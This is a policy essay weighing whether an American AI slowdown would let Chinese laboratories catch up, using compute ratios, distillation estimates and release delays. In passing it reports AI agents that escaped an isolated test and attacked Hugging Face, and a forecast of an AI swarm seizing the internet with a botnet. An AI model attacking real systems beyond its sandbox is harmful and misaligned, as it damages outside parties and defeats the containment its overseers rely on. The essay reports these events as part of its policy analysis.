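Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the essay at length, adds that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic won't make new frontier models generally available until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

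Published estimates of China's lag rose after these pauses, though the lag should have shrunk if slowing down hands China the lead. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI had a leading Chinese model six to seven months behind by late November. In July, when the gap seemed to be closing, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quoted a technology executive as saying that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

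These figures still prove very little. Mozilla and Epoch AI used different methods, and a single release can change the lag by months. The pauses lasted weeks and covered parts of two companies' work, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A delay in pretraining also takes a long time to show. GPT-4 came out about seven months after OpenAI finished pretraining it, so Anthropic's postponed run will probably have no visible effect until well into 2027. Meanwhile, the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which alone could explain a longer lag. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to those chips.

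### Amodei's plan and its limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. (OpenAI's chief scientist attributes less of the speedup to automation.) The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

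Il Foglio objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that the agents misbehaved in a test with their safeguards deliberately disabled. This is a fair criticism of the date and the damage figure, but it is a weaker answer to the underlying worry, because the test was supposed to be isolated and the agents attacked a real company.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

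1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators with lasting, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. But Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

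Amodei writes that the second step, pacing within democracies, is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that if they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This is why he wants chip controls and action against distillation alongside a slowdown, since both would increase the lead and so allow US companies to slow down more.

But Amodei gives no figure for how much of the lead should remain. Qian points out that he wants democracies to keep it "as large as possible", and she warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. If a larger lead is always better, there is never a good time to give up any of it. Amodei was more specific in a February 2025 interview described in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, where he suggested keeping a two-year lead through export controls and using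 part of it to work on safeguards. By Epoch AI's figures, the lead has not exceeded 14 months since 2023.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what the lead is worth. Amodei writes that even if Chinese projects kept control of their AI, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and that China may be stronger than the United States in several of these. He thinks "leading in AI" means little unless someone specifies in which capability, by how much and for how long. For example, a Chinese system that could break into American weapons faster than Americans could repair them would matter a great deal, but first place on a leaderboard might not.

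Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, so his objection mostly affects how strictly to apply Amodei's rule. The United States should keep a wide lead if even a brief Chinese lead would give China military dominance, but it could safely slow down more if China could be a month or two ahead at coding without much consequence.

Critics in Il Foglio and The American Conservative also call the plan a cartel, because rules that only large companies can afford would protect Anthropic from newcomers. This objection is a reason to exempt small developers, but it is irrelevant to whether China would catch up.

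### What Chinese laboratories take from American ones

A US slowdown would also slow China if China's speed depends on America's. The usual picture, in which China continues at its present speed while America falls back, would then be wrong. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

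Distillation is the best-documented form of this dependence. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published information about Chinese companies that had collected their models' outputs as training data. Toner (2026) told the Senate about the most detailed report, in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In a September report, Anthropic attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies, 151 million of them to Alibaba.

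Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The blogger behind Interconnected, who visited most of them, complains that Americans talk as if all Chinese companies distil, when the first accusations named only three. The number of messages is also a poor measure of how much anyone learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. A company with no training process of its own for some skill can improve greatly by copying the leader, but much distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

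American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot extraction attempts, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, and that the company may lose 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

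These defences may not last, according to a December 2026 ChinaTalk article on what a slowdown would do to Chinese AI. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, customers can still see the files a model edits and the tests it runs, so a Chinese laboratory can learn from these actions without seeing the reasoning, then check the code by running it.

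ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Distillation is only one of the ways followers benefit. American laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, which sellers often offer more widely and cheaply a few months later. If one of two otherwise identical laboratories waits until the same material costs a tenth as much, it gets the same result and can spend the savings elsewhere. Followers also learn from published research, gossip and espionage. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

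### Thirteen months minus six and a half

ChinaTalk bases its estimate on a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to IFP, the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese laboratories, even counting the chips that the Chinese rent abroad, and this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5 months, which is close to the lag that others have measured.

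Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so each doubling of the compute advantage is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute and D is the number of months China gains by drafting, then

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R − D.

If a law halved the compute of American laboratories, R would fall from 16 to 8 and the United States would lose 3.25 months, half of its present lead. This is much less than people might expect, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute.

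How much of the lead survives depends on D, the time China gains from drafting. D might stay at 6.5 months whatever the Americans do. But a laboratory close behind the leader has less to copy than one far behind, so drafting might instead recover a fixed share of the gap. By IFP's figures, that share is half.

| American compute | Ratio to China's | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always recovers half |
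|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut to a half | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The truth probably lies between the last two columns, because data that Chinese companies have already collected stay useful for a while. Either way, the United States could halve its laboratories' compute and stay ahead. This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that compute limits would erase a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

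These calculations describe a single cut, after which American compute grows as fast as before. A freeze would reduce the lead more. If American compute stayed the same while China's kept growing, the lead without drafting would shrink by another 3.25 months every time China's compute doubled. Chip controls that halved China's compute would restore the 3.25 months lost to a cut at home. According to Zvi, Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips for roughly this reason.

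The lead gained from each doubling of compute is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the high end, halving compute could erase today's entire lead if China kept all its gains from drafting. The essay still concludes that AI safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, because ordinary safety rules are far less drastic than halving a laboratory's compute.

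### Holding models back instead

Laboratories could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before, but thinks American regulation is moving toward such delays. ChinaTalk expects them to preserve the true gap between the two countries and perhaps widen it, because Chinese laboratories would be learning from older models.

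A slowdown could shrink the public gap while widening the true one. ChinaTalk guesses that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead, so China is seven months behind the best public models and nine behind the best internal ones. Suppose American laboratories held every model for six more months, or eight in all. If China no longer gained anything from following American models, its own compute should still keep it about 13 months behind the best internal models. It would then be only five months behind the best public ones, which would be eight months old. The true gap would have grown from nine months to 13, but leaderboards would show China catching up. If China still learned something from older models, the true gap would grow less and the public gap would shrink further. Politicians who judged the policy by public benchmarks would probably conclude that it was failing.

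Delaying releases would not prevent accidents inside a laboratory, however, such as the attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased model. It would also make stealing unreleased models more worthwhile and reduce American laboratories' revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's rule falls between the two approaches. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before letting staff use it for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Freedom Bunker. If research stopped completely during the wait, each generation of models would be delayed by two to three months, and three or four generations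 would use up a seven-month lead. The actual delay should be much shorter, because researchers could continue with the previous model. It would grow if new models became far better at research than old ones, but the wait would also be most useful then.

### How long the lead would last

The usual estimate of China's lag measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Judging a US slowdown requires the forward-looking gap, scaling01's term for how long China will take to reach the current American frontier. The two are equal only if China keeps up its past speed.

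If American progress stopped altogether, China would catch up in about seven months at its past speed. It could do much of that by copying American models, but copying couldn't take it past them once they had stopped improving. With only its own compute, China would need about 13 months to catch up. It would therefore probably take the lead between seven and 13 months after the stop. This could happen near the early end of that range, because a laboratory can distil a strong model and then improve it with its own reinforcement learning.

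A slowdown would use up the lead more gradually. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. To gain one extra year, American laboratories could work at half speed for two years. If China kept up its full speed, that would cost 12 months of lead, more than the United States has. If China slowed to three-quarters of its present speed because it had less to copy, the cost would be

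24 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 6 months,

which is just under the usual estimate of the lead. The three-quarters is only an illustration, but it shows how much Amodei's plan depends on drafting. Under his own rule, the United States can't gain even one extra year alone unless China slows down too or the lead first grows. Two years would almost certainly require an agreement with China or much tighter controls on it.

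Few people have tried to estimate China's response. ChinaTalk credits the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with working out how the United States might pace AI. But it says nobody had combined their work with the evidence on distillation to ask what would happen to Chinese AI.

### Where the estimate could fail

IFP had little evidence for estimating the effect of distillation, and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could see all its reasoning, whereas American companies now hide their models' reasoning. A large gain for a small, weak model is also poor evidence of how much a model near the frontier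 would gain. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft independently estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models because of it.

Other inputs also produce an answer that matches the measured lag, so IFP's match is less reassuring than it looks. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of 5.3 to one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio implies a lead of 7.8 months, which leaves only about a month to be explained by distillation. IFP's ratio suits the question better because it compares leading laboratories, while the Federal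 Reserve compared countries. But if the lower ratio were right, a US slowdown would do little to slow China.

The new defences against distillation offer a test of how much it helps China. If distillation shortens China's lag by 6.5 months and the defences block nine-tenths of it, the lag should grow towards a year during 2027 as China's old data lose value. If the lag stays near seven months, either the defences have failed or distillation mattered less than estimated. Tighter rules on chip rental will make the result harder to interpret, because they should also lengthen the lag. Comparing the three companies first accused with Chinese laboratories that distil less would help separate the two effects.

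Theft of a finished model could make all these calculations irrelevant, however fast American laboratories move. A slowdown may help prevent this, since Anthropic is using its six weeks partly to protect its next model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Chinese chips are improving, but a slowdown of a year or so wouldn't give China time to close the gap in compute. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's newest system for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's and that Chinese training software is less well supported. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, concludes that China can't make its own compute quickly enough to matter by 2027, because its chipmaker SMIC lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only a Dutch company builds. Astral Codex Ten writes that China itself expects to need about ten years to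 catch up in chip production, so a slowdown lasting most of a decade could give it time to close the gap.

Self-improving AI is the most serious difficulty, because the arithmetic depends on a month of lead being worth about the same next year as now. If runaway research begins, a month could be worth far more, and an American limit on automated research would slow the process that makes a lead grow. CNAS (2026) raises the concern that China could distil enough skill to start that process itself, and cites MiniMax's claim that M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training. AI research is mostly agentic coding, the area where Chinese laboratories have gained most from following American ones and where ChinaTalk thinks they are closest to the United States.

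Even if Chinese laboratories automated AI research, they would have about a sixteenth of America's compute for experiments, so their progress might accelerate much less than America's could. But nobody has measured how far good software can make up for scarce chips once AI does the research. A US limit on automated research would be safest in the months before Chinese laboratories could automate it too. After that, the United States would need either China's agreement to a similar limit or good evidence that a shortage of chips was holding China back.
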